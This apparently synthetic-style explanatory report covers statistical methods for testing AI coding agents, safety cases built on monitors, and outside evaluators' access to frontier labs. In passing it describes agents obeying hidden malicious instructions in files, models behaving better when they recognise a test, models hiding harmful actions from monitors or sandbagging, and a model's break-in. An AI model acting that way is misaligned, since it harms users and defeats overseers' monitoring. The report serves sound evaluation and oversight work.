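A program can grade each job by comparing the files before and after and logging everything the agent sends out. The team should test this grader by planting failures, including subtle ones such as a customer's address copied into a public bug report. If the grader catches only 80% of the planted failures, a clean result on 30,000 jobs provides about as much evidence as a clean result on 24,000 jobs with a perfect grader.

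People should also read transcripts. The International Network particularly recommends reading those of failed or unusual runs, which can show why a model scored badly. In a safety test, though, the dangerous errors are more likely to be among the runs that the grader passed. If the team reads the transcripts from a sample of 300 of these runs and finds nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the rest could still contain a missed failure, or about 300 in 30,000 runs. An AI scanner can read them all, but people should first check its verdicts on a sample that includes real or planted failures.

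### How many jobs to compare two agents?

The company wants to know whether the new agent's 92% is really better than the old one's 90%. It first chooses how much error it will tolerate. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the stated size. The second figure is the test's power. If each agent gets its own random set of jobs, the number needed per agent is

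*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.92 and *p*₂ = 0.90, this gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 independent jobs for each agent. Detecting a one-point difference would require roughly four times as many jobs.

Giving both agents the same jobs usually reduces this number. A job that both complete, or both fail, doesn't help to show which agent is better, so only the jobs on which they disagree matter. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, found that a 3-point gain could be more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the smaller gain disagreed less often. If *d* is the share of jobs that exactly one agent completes, the number needed is

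*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The company needs about 1,170 jobs if the agents disagree on 6% of them, and about 1,950 if they disagree on 10%. If the agents' successes are unrelated, they disagree on 16.4% and the company again needs 3,200, although it collects one set of jobs instead of two.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the same-task method needed a median of 2.15 times fewer tasks across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, which would reduce 3,200 tasks to about 1,500. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few tasks to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the answer from a standard sample-size calculator and reducing it by the correlation between the models. With three of five popular methods, this gives half the number of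 tasks needed.

The company should decide which difference matters before it sees the scores. It can use a small pilot to estimate how often the agents disagree, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to the result because the estimate is rough.

### More jobs or more attempts?

Running each job several times takes fewer resources than collecting new jobs, and it works well when an agent's results vary a lot between attempts at the same job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example in which taking more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

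Repeats help much less when an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given job. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per job and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same job. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested models on 36 programming tasks with 13 repeats of each, this divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. In the worst case, 468 pairs of runs carried about as much information as 38 independent ones, hardly more than the 36 tasks themselves.

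It also matters which kind of accuracy the company measures. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Running the model more times on the same questions can make the estimate of the first as precise as anyone likes. The second remains uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of the possible questions, and two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The company cares about the second because next month's jobs will differ from those in the test.

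### No failures in 30,000 runs

A leak is much rarer than an unfinished job, so the safety claim needs a different calculation. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each job, and the jobs are independent, its chance of no failures in *n* jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

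*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 jobs without a failure, the company can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such jobs. If one job fails, the company needs about 47,000 jobs in total to support the same claim.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 jobs is ten times better than the company requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 jobs and being rejected. Planning for 47,000 jobs and allowing one failure reduces the chance of rejecting it to about 8%.

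Robotics researchers encountered both problems in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which required a robot skill to complete 100 trials without a safety stop. A skill that needed a stop in 1% of trials would pass this test 37% of the time. One skill failed because of a single stop, but needed almost none when the researchers tested it on 300 new layouts.

A published result of zero can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 tries. Neither number can be used directly in the 3/*n* rule, and a report of "0%" that doesn't give the number of runs can't be used at all. The paper examined only one document per developer, so it doesn't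 show how common such reporting is.

For the rarest harms, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A clean result on 520 prompts hardly helps to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000. A more demanding test can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack would then provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts. These percentages are only an illustration, and someone would have to show that a real attack separates safe models from unsafe ones this well. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds, its failure doesn't help to tell them apart.

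### What the numbers take for granted

Both calculations treat the test jobs as a random sample of the jobs the agent will do in use. If they aren't, the company can't rely on a sample of either 3,200 or 30,000, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias from testing the wrong jobs.

Suppose 1 in 50 real jobs involves a file with a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent obeys 1 in 20 of these instructions. It then fails in 1 in 1,000 jobs, ten times the limit. If the test contains no such files, the agent could still complete 30,000 test jobs without a failure. It could also do so if it recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real jobs.

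The 3/*n* rule also gives too low a limit when jobs are repeated. If the company reaches 30,000 runs by doing 300 jobs 100 times each, and the correlation between attempts is only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The runs are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones, which would support a limit of roughly 6 in 10,000.

### When the model changes

Three months later, the agent's developer releases a new model. The company has to decide how much of its old evidence still applies.

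| Evidence | What to do for the new model |
|---|---|
| Failure and success rates | Measure again |
| Best prompts and settings | Tune again, on the tuning jobs only |
| Accuracy of the grader | Check again on the new model's transcripts, which may contain new kinds of error |
| Share of harmful actions that a monitor blocks | Measure again, since a stronger model may hide them better |
| Time that people need for each job | Keep, if the jobs and tools are the same |
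| File permissions and backups | Keep the design, but check that the new model can't get around them |

A small update doesn't always justify another 30,000 runs. The company could first run a few hundred jobs that were difficult for the old version, and repeat the full test if the results change. A clean result on those jobs wouldn't establish the 1-in-10,000 limit for the new version, so the company should then say it is assuming that the old limit still holds.

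Known failures need stricter tests. Suppose the old agent leaked a password because of a fault that causes a leak in 1 in 3,000 jobs. Running the new agent on 3,000 jobs without a leak wouldn't show that the fault is gone, because an agent that still had it would have a 37% chance of the same result. The company would need to run about 9,000 jobs to bring that chance down to 5%.

For a better test, the company can rebuild the situation just before the leak, confirm that the old agent usually leaks the password from there, and then run the new agent many times from the same point. The test also needs variations with different files and wording, because the developer may have trained the new model on the original incident.

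On the day the company finds the failure, it should record this closing test and the number of clean runs required. The failure stays open, and any restriction it led to stays in place, until the new agent passes, regardless of any promise that the next version is smarter. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend verifying and strengthening containment after an incident before letting agents resume work. However, their recommendation concerns the barriers around an agent, and an agent may still be trying to get past a barrier that holds.

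### Where the official guidance differs

No single official document covers everything this company needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that applies to both language models and agents. The draft covers the process from choosing objectives to reporting results, but only for automated benchmarks. The International Network's guidance, which builds on that draft, leaves out agents, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. Testing what an agent tends to do with someone's files involves all three.

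Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST the university's research findings on how reliable agents are. These findings are an important addition for anyone who plans to use an agent unsupervised, because an average score can hide the fact that an agent does the same job well one day and badly the next.

Researchers and officials disagree about whether to reuse old tests. Bean and colleagues prefer new datasets, because the people who build them control what they measure and models are less likely to have seen them. The International Network starts with a survey of public benchmarks, because its readers are outside evaluators who often have little money and want results they can compare with other people's. Bean and colleagues have the stronger case when the test informs a safety decision about particular files, but a public benchmark is good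 enough for choosing which three agents to try first.

Tests also differ in whether they are designed to be comparable or tailored. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft from NIST on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The more closely two companies follow it, the less comparable their results may be. The International Network tries to make tests both comparable and tailored by keeping the scoring the same and letting the prompts and settings vary with each test's purpose.

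The documents also differ in force. NIST's practices are voluntary, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the International Network, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result should follow from the test), external validity (it should apply outside the test) and reproducibility (others should get the same result when they repeat the test). A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a test meets these demanding standards.

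Guidance on other methods is still being published. In late November, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", and uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something. The checklist for published papers from the *Frontier Lag* audit is much less demanding than any of these documents, so researchers may be more likely to follow it.

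### Combining tests with safeguards

The company can rely on more than the agent's good behaviour. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four kinds of argument that developers could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These arguments also work for smaller harms.

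An inability argument would be that the agent can't open the customer list, so it can't leak it. A control argument would be that a monitor blocks any attempt to leak the list. A trustworthiness argument would be that the agent could leak the list but reliably chooses not to. A deference argument would be that another, trusted AI system vouches for the agent. Schulz orders these from easiest to hardest to make.

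Combining arguments can make the testing much cheaper. Suppose the agent attempts no harmful action in 3,000 representative jobs, so the company can put the rate of attempts below 1 in 1,000. It then plants 29 harmful actions, and its monitor blocks them all. A monitor that missed 10% would do that less than 5% of the time. If both limits hold, harm gets through in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs, and the company has reached its target with a tenth of the runs. (Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the combined claim is at least 90%, not 95%.)

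The weakest step in this arithmetic is the assumption that planted actions are as hard to catch as real ones. A capable agent that wants to hide a leak won't write it the way a tester would. Monitors can also make the same mistake as the agent they watch, as Anthropic's did when they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that it was in a simulation. A good safety case lists such assumptions so that critics can challenge them. It should also specify what would lead to approval being withdrawn, such as a single blocked leak in real use.

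A safety case lets a reader see which claim depends on 30,000 runs and which depends on somebody's opinion. It doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and an organisation that has already decided to release can still find something to write in every section.

### Is this too slow?

One objection to rigorous testing is that it takes too long when developers release new models every few weeks. A company that spent three months testing would approve an agent its competitors had already replaced. It would also go without a better model in the meantime, which matters particularly if the new model writes safer code than the old one. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can lock in measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

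Researchers have made enormous progress with tests that would fail most of the requirements above. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", Quanta Magazine reports. But researchers mostly used these tests to decide which idea to try next. If a benchmark ranked the wrong model first, someone lost a few months of work, while a wrong decision about access to files can be impossible to reverse.

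The company can do much of the slow work while it is still using the old model, including collecting jobs, testing its grader, writing the plan and agreeing on the pass mark. The runs may be quick. If each takes an hour and costs $5, 30,000 of them cost $150,000 and finish in two and a half days with 500 running at once. A small company couldn't afford that, and the International Network says it's an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

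A small company can still make a more limited claim. Kaur compares AI testing with the history of medicine, where early regulators took the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept using trials but began asking how much a trial of a given size could show. Similarly, 300 jobs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. That is far from good enough for the customer database, but it may be fine for an agent that works on a copy of the code and can't reach the internet.

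The company can then widen the agent's access as evidence comes in from real work, with a person approving each change. At 1,000 supervised jobs a day, it would have 30,000 in a month. But if it switches to a new model every three weeks, the count reaches 21,000 before restarting, which supports a limit of only 1 in 7,000. To reach 1 in 10,000, it would have to keep the same model for nine more days.

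## What access, time and independence do outside testers need?

Outside testers of a frontier model mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, whereas a company testing a coding agent on its own files can look at anything it likes. This limits what outside testers can conclude.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
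| Public product | What users can get from it today | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Why it fails, and whether it is holding back |
| Visible reasoning | Some causes of failure, and some signs of cheating or test awareness | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal models and training information | Dangers before release, and what training may have taught the model to hide | Whether the company's records are complete |
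| Staff interviews | What the records mean and what worries the people who wrote them | Whether those people are right, or candid |

Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can download them, train them further and examine their internals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's 2025 tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

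For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with a version that showed its reasoning. METR relied largely on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

Internal access matters because models can do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About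 Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Outside testers can learn as much from a developer's documents as from its models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

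A company may also word its public and private reports differently. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

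Anthropic's policy has a threshold that includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress, but nobody can measure the speed of research well enough to tell a 1.97-fold increase from a twofold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version of the risk report would have had little reason to suspect this.

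### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed that report as part of a much larger assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent about 28 person-weeks on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

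Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'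 models.

The public benchmark evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's more confident estimate of "about twice" depends on other evidence, much of which readers can't see.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff don't agree on how much AI contributed. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible given how badly programmers misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 trial.

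### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed those conclusions. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered.

| Question | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| How fast have benchmark scores risen? | Partly, since METR published its estimates and showed how they change with the method |
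| Do Anthropic's internal measures show the same thing? | No, Anthropic redacted key measures and its estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Will bottlenecks slow progress down? | No, Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
| How much of the increase is due to AI? | Only by weighing METR's judgement and some of its reasons |
| How does Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety? | No, Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion |

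Earlier redactions mattered less. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, it judged the company's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. This time, METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

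There are reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR took no payment. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who has seen the company's data, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he is not neutral.

A tester that refuses money still isn't fully independent. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and its work of looking inside AI companies depends on that access.

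### Employees in all but name?

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| Arrangement | Scope | Staff and time | Publication |
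|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessment | Six people | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months | Public reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site | The same terms as Apollo Research |

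The terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of 12 September.

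Testers who spend six weeks on one question may get a clearer answer than those who spend months looking around a company more generally. But broad access is better for finding problems nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's own first search, for example, missed the January break-in by a Claude model.

OpenAI has the right to request delays, and even a short one could push an assessment past the decision it was meant to inform. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days after calling the model Critical. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers notice if something important was off limits.

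METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, but it takes free access and tokens from companies, which it also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

### From access to evidence

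Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of ensuring that outside access produces useful results. Testers with access still need to know what to look for. In the auditing game on sandbagging, skilled testers who could look inside the models still misjudged most of them at first. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

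The weak point of METR's assessment is that another group could disagree with its 80% estimate but couldn't redo the work without the same access. Two steps would help without revealing any secrets to the public. The tester could publish its questions at the start, then report which requests the company declined. A second team could also review the redacted evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion.

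Companies have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the redactions on the same grounds but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check.

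That reason makes sense for a company that wants AI development to slow down. But almost any good evidence about what makes research faster would be useful to a competitor, so the same reason could justify redacting nearly everything that matters in this kind of assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to.

Testers can reassure companies about leaks by limiting who sees sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. These precautions make it easier for a company to let testers in, but they don't help outside readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then check the evidence without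 revealing it to competitors, provided they had expert help and could keep it confidential.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require outside testers, but developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use independent external evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter because few groups can do this work.

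In the United States, outside testing has depended mostly on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is loose enough that Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, even though the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

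In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessors and paperwork more easily than new competitors can. But Amodei's rules are for frontier labs, and the waiting period would most disadvantage the lab with the strongest internal model. A more likely form of capture is that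 the leading companies persuade legislators to define "outside testing" as whatever those companies already allow, including the right to redact the most informative evidence.

The waiting period would also have to be long enough to complete the testing. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit into 90 days but not 60, and Apollo Research's work at OpenAI took four months, which is too long for either. Evaluators already inside the lab could start sooner, but only if the law also gave them access to the new model before the waiting period began.
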